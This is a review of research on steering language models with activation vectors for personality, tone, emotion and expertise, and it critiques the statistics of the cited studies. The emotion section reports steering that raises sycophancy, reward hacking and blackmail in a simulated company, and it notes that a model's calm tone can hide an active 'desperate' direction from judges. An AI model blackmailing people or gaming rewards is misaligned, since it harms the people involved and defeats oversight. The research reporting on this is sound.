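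The vectors can also be combined. Adding "outgoing" to "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The researchers measured this by having the model respond to scenarios adapted from the BFI-44, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. On PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions, single-trait steering averaged 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 8.39 for a prompt with one adjective.

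In another version, the model reads the conversation before each reply and chooses a strength for each trait. A food-truck owner having a bad day can then sound overwhelmed instead of composed. A judge preferred these replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. MMLU scores changed by no more than a point, but the model chose strengths near zero for those questions, so this result is weak evidence about how personality steering affects knowledge.

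Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly perpendicular. To test whether the traits move separately, they held "outgoing" at a strength of 1 and varied "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is good evidence that one pair of traits moves separately, but the Big Five form ten pairs, and others may overlap more. In the same model, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed in partly similar directions.

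Results differ on how much the traits overlap. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found nearly perpendicular directions. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured cosine similarities of 0.682 between extraversion and openness and −0.554 between agreeableness and neuroticism, but only 0.246 between extraversion and agreeableness, the pair that Feng and colleagues tested. The studies used different texts and methods to find their vectors, so the overlap may partly reflect how people in the training texts talk.

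### What happens when two vectors overlap

A small example shows why a rough claim of independence can cause trouble. Let the extraversion vector be e = (1, 0) and the openness vector be o = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Suppose that someone wants a sociable model with conventional tastes, and so adds 2e and subtracts 2o:

2e − 2o = (2, 0) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −1.6)

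The projection onto e rises, and the projection onto o falls, by only 0.8 each, because more than half of the intended change has cancelled out. If the person had wanted more of both traits, each projection would have risen by 3.2 instead of the intended 2.

Steering more strongly can make up for the cancellation. Using 5e − 5o gives (2, −4), which changes the two projections by 2 and −2. But it also moves the activation by about 4.5, compared with 2.8 if the vectors were perpendicular, and larger shifts are more likely to make the text incoherent.

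One could instead replace o with the part of it that is perpendicular to e, which is u = (0, 1) after rescaling. Adding or subtracting u leaves extraversion alone. However, each unit of u moves the activation only 0.8 along the original openness vector, and adding e still raises openness:

| Edit | Change along e | Change along o |
|---|---|---|
| 2e | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2e + 2o | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2e − 2o | 0.8 | −0.8 |
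| 2e − 2u | 2.0 | −0.4 |

When Bhandari and colleagues forced all five trait vectors to be perpendicular, steering became much weaker, so they separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suspect that some of the content the vectors share is needed for coherent text.

One sample reply from the study may show overlap between traits. With conscientiousness turned down, Llama-3-8B-Instruct said, as expected, that it would "just wing" an essay, but it also said "I'll probably fail" and "My brain hurts!", which sound more like neuroticism. The vectors for the two traits had a cosine similarity of −0.411, so subtracting conscientiousness adds some neuroticism. Those remarks could also be a sign that the text was starting to break down.

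### Retraining each direction on steered activations

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address the problem when they find the vectors. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a text shows a high or low level of a trait, and use its learned weights as the steering vector.

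A probe normally learns from unsteered activations. If someone has already steered extraversion at an earlier layer, the activations that reach the openness vector's layer look different from the ones its probe learned from. The researchers therefore train the probes one after another:

1. Train a probe for the first trait on ordinary activations.
2. Steer with that vector at randomly chosen strengths, and record the activations at the layer for the second trait.
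3. Train the second probe on a mixture of steered and unsteered activations.
4. Continue in the same way, with all the earlier vectors active when training each new probe.

In the example above, steering with random amounts of e changes the first number in the activation but not whether the original text showed openness. A probe that relied on the first number would make mistakes, so during training the probe learns to rely on the second, and its direction turns from (0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1). Removing the overlap by hand would have the same effect here. In a real model, retraining also accounts for how the layers in between change the first edit.

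Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness. Traits are scored from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, so a large rise suggests that the text is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
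| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes retrained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The separately trained probes did more damage to the text and hardly changed the personality. Retraining was much better on both counts, although perplexity still rose by 46%. Even with retraining, the more traits a user steers at once, the less strongly each can be steered before the text degrades. Because each probe depends on the earlier ones, inserting a new trait near the start of the sequence would presumably require retraining all the later ones.

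For each item of the BFI-44, the steered model wrote a sentence of fewer than 15 words about itself, and GPT-4 turned the sentences into ratings. The trait scores therefore measure self-description, although Hoppe and colleagues regard them as a measure of behaviour because a separate model does the scoring. They also tuned the steering strengths to do well on this kind of score, so the scores need some care. The results show that the retrained vectors work together, at least for self-description.

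### Choosing the layer

The failure with random layers is unsurprising because the same trait can be easy to steer at one layer and almost impossible at another. At a strength of 1, Feng and colleagues' "careless" vectors scored 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25.

Bhandari and colleagues argue that the best layer to steer depends on the prompt as well as the trait, and they steer at two layers. The first is fixed for each trait. They find it by steering very slightly on neutral prompts and seeing where the next-token probabilities change most. They choose the second for each new prompt, picking the layer where steering would most change the model's output scores. They give the fixed layer a weight of 0.8 and the prompt's layer 0.2.

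They measured success as the gap between a model's trait scores when steered up and when steered down, again on a scale from 1 to 5. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap averaged 2.64 with the hybrid method, 1.47 with only the fixed layer and 0.98 with only the prompt's layer. For neuroticism, the prompt's layer alone produced a gap of 0.20, but adding it to the fixed layer raised the gap from 1.75 to 3.00.

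Surprisingly, a layer with so little effect on its own helps a lot. The researchers suggest that a small change early in a reply grows as the model continues from its own words, but they did not test this directly. The advantage was smaller in Gemma-3-4B, where the hybrid method averaged 2.8 and the fixed layer averaged 2.06. Both ways of choosing a layer are based on where the output changes most, whether or not the change is related to the trait.

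The hybrid method worked in all five models tested, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. Llama's MMLU score fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Ministral-8B's fell by up to 5.4 points, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of difficult science questions, fell by up to 9.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors, and concluded that personality occupies a small shared space. The percentage is high partly because five vectors can vary along only four dimensions once PCA has subtracted their average. Three components would account for at least 75% of the variation even if the vectors were all perpendicular.

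### Strength, data and kind of behaviour

The trait scores in the *PERSONA* table mostly rise with steering strength, but the table stops at a strength of 2. Bas and Novak tried higher strengths and found that scores rose and then fell. Stock characters, such as pirates, and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, at modest strengths. The Big Five traits and misaligned behaviours, such as deception, peaked lower and declined sooner, and public figures did worst.

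This ranking doesn't match the same paper's comparison with prompting, where steered stock characters, such as pirates and vegans, averaged only 67.1 out of 100, far below personality traits. Bas and Novak base their conclusion about dispositions and facts on that comparison. The results for public figures support the conclusion in both experiments, but those for stock characters support it only in the comparison with prompting.

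They also found that vectors made from more examples could be used at greater strengths. For a vegan persona, a small set of examples gave the best results at low strengths, while with a larger set the trait kept growing as the strength increased. Averaging more examples should reduce noise. But the difference between the two averages also shrank as the sets grew, so the vectors were probably shorter and would have needed larger multipliers even if they were no less noisy.

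The paper's near-zero correlation between separation and steering is based on only 50 behaviours, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24. That rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The paper also describes the measure inconsistently, as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another.

Hoppe and colleagues choose each trait's layer by how well it separates high from low examples, and random layers did far worse. This is compatible with the previous result, because separation may help find the best layer for extraversion without predicting whether extraversion will be easier to steer than deception.

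### Whether a changed score is a changed disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Questionnaires are useful for measuring dispositions in people because someone who agrees with "I see myself as someone who is talkative" usually does talk more than average. There is little reason to assume that language models' answers predict their behavior in the same way. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models often fail to act in line with the traits they report. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire statements to realistic situations and compared 25 models on four traits. The models' self-reports often failed to predict even which models would show more of a trait in those situations.

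Those studies compared answers to different prompts, and the prompts themselves might have put a model into different states. Steering allows a tighter test because a researcher can add the same vector in both cases. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models filled in the BFI-44 and a questionnaire about risky activities. In separate sessions, they played two gambling games, deciding when to stop turning over cards or pumping up a balloon as the risk of losing grew.

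The researchers made Big Five vectors from the personality profile that goes with risk-taking in people: high openness and extraversion, with low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made other vectors from descriptions of a risk-loving person. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by random vectors of the same size.

These two groups of vectors changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the gambling in none of 40. A model steered this way would call itself a risk-taker and still gamble as before. Increasing the strength to eight times the usual setting did not change the gambling either.

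By contrast, vectors made from the models' own choices in the games changed the gambling in all 16 cases but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. These vectors don't seem to capture a general willingness to take risks either, because a vector made from one game kept only about 7% of its effect in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report, giving them opposite signs. Reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

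This is strong evidence against treating a questionnaire score as a disposition, though it covers only risk-taking. In people, the Big Five are fairly loosely linked to risk-taking, so an extraversion vector might still change other things that extraverts do. Feng and colleagues found a hint of this kind of effect. Their "inventive" vector raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 25.3% to 29.8%, while the opposite vector, "consistent", lowered it to 20.5%. But a disposition should also persist across settings, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports that the effects of Big Five vectors depended heavily on context. If the prompt described a personality, the model followed the prompt.

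*Persona Vectors in Games* gives the best evidence that steering changes behaviour. It steers altruism, which is not one of the Big Five but is close to agreeableness. In the Dictator Game, Qwen 2.5-7B gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. Its justifications also changed. Between strengths of −3 and 3, the word "utility" fell from 1.5 uses per reply to almost none, and "kind" rose from none to about one.

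The vector may have carried over so well because its training questions were about charitable giving and helping colleagues, which resembles deciding how much money to share. It also did not work as a simple scale from selfish to generous, since below a strength of −2 the model began to offer more money again in two of the games.

A vector for forgiveness made the model's replies more forgiving in every game, as rated by GPT-4.1-mini, but made its choices less forgiving in several. In one of these, the other player had betrayed the model's trust, and the model had to decide how much money to risk on them again. When strongly steered, it talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and dwell on what both might gain.

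The judge was given both the amounts and the justifications, and it still scored the cautious replies higher. Feng et al., Hoppe et al. and Bhandari et al. all relied on judges of this kind for their trait scores. Agreement between judges and human experts doesn't remove the problem, since the same wording could also sway the experts.

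## Tone and emotion, and their side effects

A judge that responds to wording can misjudge a model's dispositions, but it is better suited to judging tone, which is largely a matter of wording. A reply that readers find friendly has a friendly tone. However, asking for one tone tends to change other aspects of tone, and some of those changes look like changes in competence. Emotion vectors add another problem because they can change what a model does while its tone stays composed.

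### How one style changes another

Developers often put a style word such as "helpful", "empathetic" or "concise" in a chatbot's instructions. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and found that about half of the agents used only one such word. They then measured what else each word changes.

Their method compares two replies to the same opening message. For one reply, the system prompt gives only the topic of the conversation. For the other, it adds a request such as "Please be concise in your response". A model judge picks the reply that shows more of the style being measured, such as expertise or friendliness, with no ties allowed. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the styled reply wins. If concise replies have a win rate of 50% on expertise, asking for conciseness made no difference to how expert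 the model sounded, and a lower rate means it sounded less expert. The researchers used 200 opening messages, half of them tasks and half everyday remarks, and tested every combination of twelve requested styles and twelve judged ones.

Averaged over Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, concise replies won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Asking for impartiality made replies seem less empathetic (40.1%), while asking for empathy made them seem slightly more impartial (57.6%). The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it could not predict these asymmetries by itself.

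Some of these side effects may be due to length, because concise replies are shorter and a judge may find longer replies more expert. Cho and colleagues therefore ran a second round of experiments, with eight models and thirteen styles, in which they asked for a set number of words based on how much each model normally wrote in answer to the same message. Side effects remained common. On average, 59% of the 156 pairs of different styles had win rates at least ten percentage points away from 50%.

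That round left out "concise", because nobody can ask for shorter replies while holding length constant. So the effect of conciseness on apparent expertise could still be mostly an effect of length. The second round also reversed one earlier result, at least for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Its replies seemed less efficient than usual when the prompt asked it to be an expert.

### Why friendly replies seem less professional

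To decide which side effects to try to fix, Cho and colleagues scored each pair of styles by how much the result defied expectation:

score = |n − z| · min(|n|, |z|)

Here n is the win rate's distance from 50%, and z measures how similar in meaning the two style words are, compared with the average pair. The researchers rescaled both to comparable units. The score counts only if n and z have opposite signs and the effect is statistically significant. "Friendly" and "professional" are closer in meaning than most pairs, so one might expect them to rise together. If professionalism falls instead, the score is high.

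In everyday conversation, sounding less professional was the top-scoring side effect of friendliness in six of the eight models. Cho and colleagues looked for the cause in 500 pairs of replies from Gemma 4 E4B. In 62% of the pairs, only the friendly reply contained an exclamation mark. This was true of 67% of the pairs where the judge found the friendly reply less professional, and 29% of the others. Friendly replies also used more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and included more good wishes and follow-up questions. The researchers conclude that friendly replies gained signs of informality rather than losing any particular professional content. These are correlations, and a direct test would be to delete the exclamation marks and have the judge compare the replies again.

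If they are right, this side effect differs from the overlap between Big Five vectors. Readers find an exclamation mark both friendlier and less professional, and making two vectors perpendicular can't change that.

### Restoring the lost style with a vector

The researchers next tried to restore the suppressed style by steering. They built each vector from pairs of short prompts that named a topic and a required style and ended with "Response:". One prompt in each pair required a style such as "EXPERT", and the other required "DEFAULT". They recorded the activation at the final colon, before the model had written anything, and averaged the differences across 480 pairs.

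The 480 pairs include only ten distinct ones, each counted 48 times in the average. Each pair corresponds to a user message, but the prompts omit the message and vary only by topic, and each domain has ten topics. The resulting vector also captures how the model represents an instruction to be expert, which may not be the same as how expert writing differs from ordinary writing. Chen and colleagues computed their persona vectors from complete replies.

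For each style, the researchers tried seven layers in the middle of the model and kept the one where steering most improved that style. They then stored the vector in the model's file as a bias, a constant that the layer's feed-forward step adds at every token. The arithmetic is the same as ordinary steering with s = 1. In the test, the prompt asked for one style, such as friendliness, while the vector steered the model towards the style that the request had suppressed.

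They did this with six open-weight models, each in everyday and task conversations, which makes twelve settings. These are the win rates for everyday conversation:

| Model | Requested style | Before | Steered | Suppressed style | Before | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Friendly | 97% | 59% | Professional | 16% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Friendly | 84% | 57% | Professional | 23% | 49% |
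| GPT-OSS-20B | Friendly | 87% | 64% | Professional | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Curious | 87% | 48% | Informative | 34% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Friendly | 94% | 78% | Professional | 15% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Friendly | 95% | 73% | Professional | 9% | 41% |

In all twelve settings, steering reduced the side effect but also weakened the requested style. The average win rate for the requested style fell from 78% to 56%. In five settings it ended below 50%, which means the model showed less of the style than it would have without the request.

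In one of the twelve settings, the side effect was too much professionalism, so the researchers steered away from it. In the other eleven, the aim was a win rate above 50% for both styles. Steering achieved this in one setting. A prompt that asked for both styles achieved it in nine, as did fine-tuning on replies to such a prompt, although some of these win rates were only 51% or 52%.

The first round had shown the same trade-off for conciseness. When Llama 3 8B was told to be concise, an expertise vector raised its win rate on expertise from 28% to 66% but lowered its win rate on conciseness from 81% to 37%. But an empathy vector made the same model's curious replies both more empathetic and more curious.

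The comparison is somewhat unfair to steering. The researchers chose each layer only for its effect on the suppressed style, without checking its effect on the requested one, and they used a single steering strength. A weaker strength might have balanced the two styles better. Still, this steering recipe worked less well than adding a second adjective to the prompt.

### Sounding expert and being correct

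In these experiments, a reply counts as expert if it sounds expert to the language model that judges it. The judge's instructions include the two replies but not the message they answer, so the judge cannot reliably check whether a reply addresses the question. Many of the messages have no correct answer anyway, such as "Excuse me. Is this seat taken?" and "That is the most beautiful sunset!"

A wrong answer full of technical terms could therefore score higher than a short, correct one. The low score for concise replies is not evidence that a model knows less when it writes briefly, and a vector that restores apparent expertise may add only vocabulary and detail.

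Preferences were fairly consistent between the two judges. GPT-OSS-120B, the main judge in the second round, agreed with GPT-5.5 on 76% of about 844,000 comparisons, and the two judges' average win rates correlated at 0.98. Cho and colleagues describe this as a check on sensitivity to the choice of judge, not as evidence that people would agree with the judges.

Changing a model's tone can also affect its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on replies that had been rewritten to express more empathy and reassurance. Although the rewriting instructions required preserving all factual details and technical accuracy, the models became less reliable and more sycophantic. A warmth vector might not have the same effect as fine-tuning, but the result is a good reason to test accuracy separately, using questions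 with known answers.

### Emotion directions in Claude

Some researchers try to steer the emotion behind a reply as well as its tone. In the best-known work, *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that related emotions have similar directions. The main axes of variation roughly match valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), which psychologists use to describe human emotion. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with ones the researchers extracted from third-person stories, so the model seems to use some of the same machinery for a character's fear as for a speaker's.

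The emotional significance of a situation activates a direction, across many kinds of context. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) compare this to appraisal, the process by which people evaluate an event and so come to feel a particular emotion about it. They are otherwise critical of Anthropic's conclusions.

Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it showed misaligned behaviour, including sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). In a simulated company where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so 22% of the time without steering, according to Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026). Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced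 it to zero.

The opposite effects are evidence against the idea that any large vector disrupts the model's judgment, because adding "calm" should then have caused trouble as well. The rise to 72% is also hard to explain as general damage, since blackmail takes a coherent series of steps. The experiment does not show that desperation caused the original 22%, because calm could prevent blackmail whatever the reason for it.

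It also doesn't settle how the vector works. A desperate character in a story is more likely to do something drastic, so a vector that overlaps with directions derived from stories might work by making the model act out such a character. It would then partly be a persona vector, like the ones for evil or sycophancy. This matters little for predicting blackmail, but it would matter for generalisation, because a vector that works through role-play might have less effect in tasks that don't resemble a story.

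Jeong also notes Anthropic's finding that the model could appear composed while its "desperate" direction was highly active. This matters for all the work that uses judges, because a judge reading for tone would miss the activity, while projecting the activations onto the direction would reveal it. Here the model's behaviour changed in a way that its tone did not reveal, whereas style words can change how competent a reply seems without any known change in ability.

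### Emotion vectors in small open models

Jeong compared two ways of finding similar directions in much smaller models, using 20 of Anthropic's emotions. In the first, the model wrote ten stories about each emotion, and Jeong recorded the activations halfway through each story. In the second, the model read three ready-made passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token. Both methods took activations from the middle layer and subtracted an average for neutral text.

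Emotion vectors from writing were more distinct than those from reading in all seven comparisons. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, the average cosine similarity between emotions was 0.357 for writing and 0.665 for reading. Similarity also depended on the layer. The emotions were almost indistinguishable a quarter of the way through the model, where the average similarity was 0.960, and at the last layer, where it was 0.930.

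Even the best vectors for opposite emotions pointed in somewhat similar directions. The vectors for happy and sad had a cosine similarity of 0.322 in SmolLM2, and no model gave a negative value for any such pair. Jeong points out that activations in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the text. In Gemma 3 1B, even activations for unrelated factual sentences had an average similarity of 0.988.

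Subtracting neutral text may also contribute. Suppose that happy stories have an average activation of (3, 2), sad stories (3, −2) and neutral text (0, 0). The first number reflects emotional writing in general, and only the second separates happy from sad. Subtracting the neutral average leaves (3, 2) and (3, −2), whose cosine similarity is 0.38. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (3, 0), would leave (0, 2) and (0, −2), whose similarity is −1. Adding the "happy" vector (3, 2) would make text more emotional as well as happier.

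Jeong then steered nine models, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The steering strength was a fraction of the activation's length, so 0.02 meant an edit of 2% at every layer. Jeong ran a separate emotion classifier on the text from before and after steering, and it detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 cases. The "hostile" and "happy" vectors moved the text in different directions, so the shifts were not a general effect of adding any vector.

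In GPT-2, the change was abrupt. With a "calm" vector and an aggressive prompt, increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the classifier's probability for anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised its probability for joy from 0.001 to 0.527. Joy is not the same as calm, but the classifier has only seven categories, so it may not distinguish calm text from text that is merely pleasant.

Stronger steering broke some models but not others. When the strength increased from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose from 30 to 52 in GPT-2 but from 15 to 1,870 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma 3 1B, perplexity fell from 40 to 25 because the model had started repeating itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee good text. Under steering, Qwen also sometimes switched to Chinese words related to the target emotion, and an instruction-tuned Gemma produced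 emoji.

These tests measure the emotion a reader would find in the text, so they are closer to Cho and colleagues' style measurements than to Anthropic's blackmail experiment. They show that small models have usable emotion directions, but not that those directions affect decisions.

### Other ways to find and use emotion vectors

Directions of this kind can also come from a sparse autoencoder, such as the surprise feature that researchers have steered in a reasoning model. Other directions come from labelled text. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether models make rational choices. It takes its emotion vectors from a probe on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, and chooses steering settings that balance the strength of the emotion against the quality of the text.

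A probe that recognises emotions well won't necessarily steer them well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own probes. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about an emotion, but later layers might not use the direction the probe learned. Testing whether they do requires generating text with that direction added to the activations.

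Training a steering module may help limit side effects. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) trains a small module to shift a model's activations towards a chosen emotion, with a penalty for changing the meaning of the text. The module worked across several languages. This method takes more effort than difference in means, but difference in means has no comparable way to specify what should stay the same.

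Emotion steering may also affect how well a model performs tasks. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered emotions during reasoning problems, subjective writing, safety tests and multi-step tasks. Some emotions improved both ability and safety. The effects did not simply grow with the strength of the emotion, which Sun and colleagues consider consistent with psychological theories.

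The general damage from strong steering could explain part of that pattern. A benefit at low strength could turn into harm at high strength even if the emotion played no part in the decline. Steering with random vectors of the same length, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for risk-taking, would help separate the effect of the emotion from the general damage.

### What the researchers claim about feelings

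Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of perception and behaviour like those of people influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything. Jeong uses the term the same way and also makes no claim about subjective experience.

Goldenberg and Gross think even the functional claim goes too far. In their view, the two main functions of emotions are to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person processes what comes next. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. They accept that Claude does something like the first but see no evidence of the second, and they suggest that Anthropic has found the model's concepts of emotions rather than emotional states.

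One of their arguments is that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, since the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. They therefore think a single, stable "fear" vector is more like the meaning of a word than an emotion. But the existence of such a vector is poor evidence of consistency, because taking a difference in mean activations would produce one even if every instance of fear looked different inside the model.

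They also argue that a model cannot reorganise its processing because each pass has a fixed structure. The layers and weights are fixed, but the attention step uses the current activations to determine how much each earlier token contributes, so adding an emotion vector could change what the model attends to. Researchers can measure whether a "desperate" vector narrows attention to threats.

Researchers could also test whether the emotion persists by steering for a few sentences, stopping, and checking whether the projection onto the emotion's direction stays high. For comparison, they would need to replace the steered sentences with neutral ones and recompute the activations, because the model might just be responding to the desperate text it had already written.

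## Steering a model towards a domain expert

Expertise is a good target for testing whether steering can improve a model's answers as well as its manner, because researchers can check whether a chemistry answer is correct more easily than whether a model is desperate. The work grew out of the common prompting trick of telling a model that it is a doctor or a lawyer before asking a medical or legal question. The trick has a poor record on factual questions, so several groups have tried adding a representation of the expert to the model's activations instead.

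### Telling a model that it is an expert

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues asked open models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects, using prompts that included one of 162 roles, 112 of them occupations. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some lowered it. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the subject than with roles that didn't.

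They also found that accuracy rose a lot when they used the best role for each question, chosen after seeing which roles led to the right answer. But when they tried to pick the role in advance, most of their methods barely beat a random choice, and with Qwen they did worse than random. Among 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck, so a gain that appears only in hindsight is poor evidence that the role helped, and the same problem applies to role vectors.

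Later tests have been more mixed. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tried expert prompts with nine models on 27 tasks. Accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result was for Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of tasks when given an expert tailored to each question, such as "expert in ancient history". With very narrow experts, the largest Gemma 2 model did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. On average, each step towards a more specialised expert raised accuracy by 0.8 of a percentage point.

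Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but it shows how much a prompt can change a score without adding relevant information.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports clearer harm. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert prompt and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when prompted as a maths expert. Yet expert prompts improved scores for extracting information and explaining science, and a long "safety monitor" prompt raised refusals on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2%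 to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with what models learn in post-training, such as format, tone and refusal, but interfere with recalling facts from pretraining.

The results in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fit that account. A model scored replies to 1,140 open-ended questions out of 5. Expert prompts matched to the question raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Because accuracy hardly changed (4.054 to 4.005), much of the apparent expertise may be style.

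### Making a vector for an occupation

Potertì and colleagues built on Zheng and colleagues' result by asking whether changing a model's activations could achieve what prompting had not. They made vectors for 29 occupations and tested them on 2,457 MMLU questions in seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

For each role, the researchers searched a large collection of character descriptions for entries containing the role's name, such as a pharmaceutical chemist who analyses medical devices. Claude 3.5 Haiku then wrote short requests, which the researchers contrasted with general instructions to get each role's vector. A chemist vector made this way reflects what a chemist might ask rather than the answers needed on a chemistry test.

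The published full results are for Qwen-7B-Chat because its response to steering was the most similar to the other models'. For each subject, the table shows the matching role with the largest gain, with scores calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | Questions | Role | No steering | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 492 | Financial analyst | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
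| Engineering and computing | 247 | Data scientist | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Law | 200 | Lawyer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Maths | 287 | Mathematician | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Medicine | 241 | Doctor | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Natural science | 590 | Chemist | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Politics | 200 | Politician | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Psychology | 200 | Psychologist | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Steering improved scores in seven of the eight subjects, but the researchers found no direction that helped in psychology. Outside engineering and maths, the gains were only two or three percentage points, roughly the size of the random error expected from tests this short.

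The vectors were also less specific than their names suggest. An ecologist vector at strength 1 raised the engineering and computing score to 0.52, the same score the data scientist vector produced at strength 3. In the smallest models, scores rose in unrelated subjects as well as matching ones.

### The mathematician vector and sampling error

The largest relative gain in the paper's main table is 25%, for the mathematician vector in maths. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.30, or about 17 more correct answers out of 287.

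The starting score was no better than chance. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 0.25, or about 72 correct answers, and the unsteered model got about 69. The standard error, the typical random variation in a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected score and n is the number of questions. For someone guessing at these questions, it is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 287) ≈ 0.026

About 95% of guessers would score between 0.20 and 0.30, within two standard errors of 0.25. The steered model scored 0.30, at the top of that range, so even if nothing else were wrong, its score would be weak evidence that it had begun to do any maths.

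The model answered the same questions before and after steering, so a more precise test can use the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 30 changed, a net gain of 17 would be convincing, because random changes would typically give a net difference of about √30, or 5.5. If 150 changed, the typical difference would be about 12, and a gain of 17 would be unremarkable. The two accuracy scores alone aren't enough to work out how many answers changed.

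### Choosing the vector on the test questions

A larger problem is that Potertì and colleagues chose each vector using the same questions on which they reported its score. They computed candidates for every role at several token positions and at each layer in the first 80% of the model, leaving out the later layers to avoid vectors that directly promote the letters A to D. For each steering strength, they tested the candidates on the questions in the matching subject, kept the layer and position with the highest score, and reported that score.

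They ran the models 213 million times in total. Dividing by 29 roles, 2,457 questions and seven models gives about 427 settings per role in each model, or a little over 200 at each strength.

Suppose that none of these vectors had any effect on the model's maths, and that it simply guessed afresh under each one. A typical score would be 0.25, but the best score would be higher, and it would grow with the number of attempts:

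| Independent attempts | Average best score from guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.32 |

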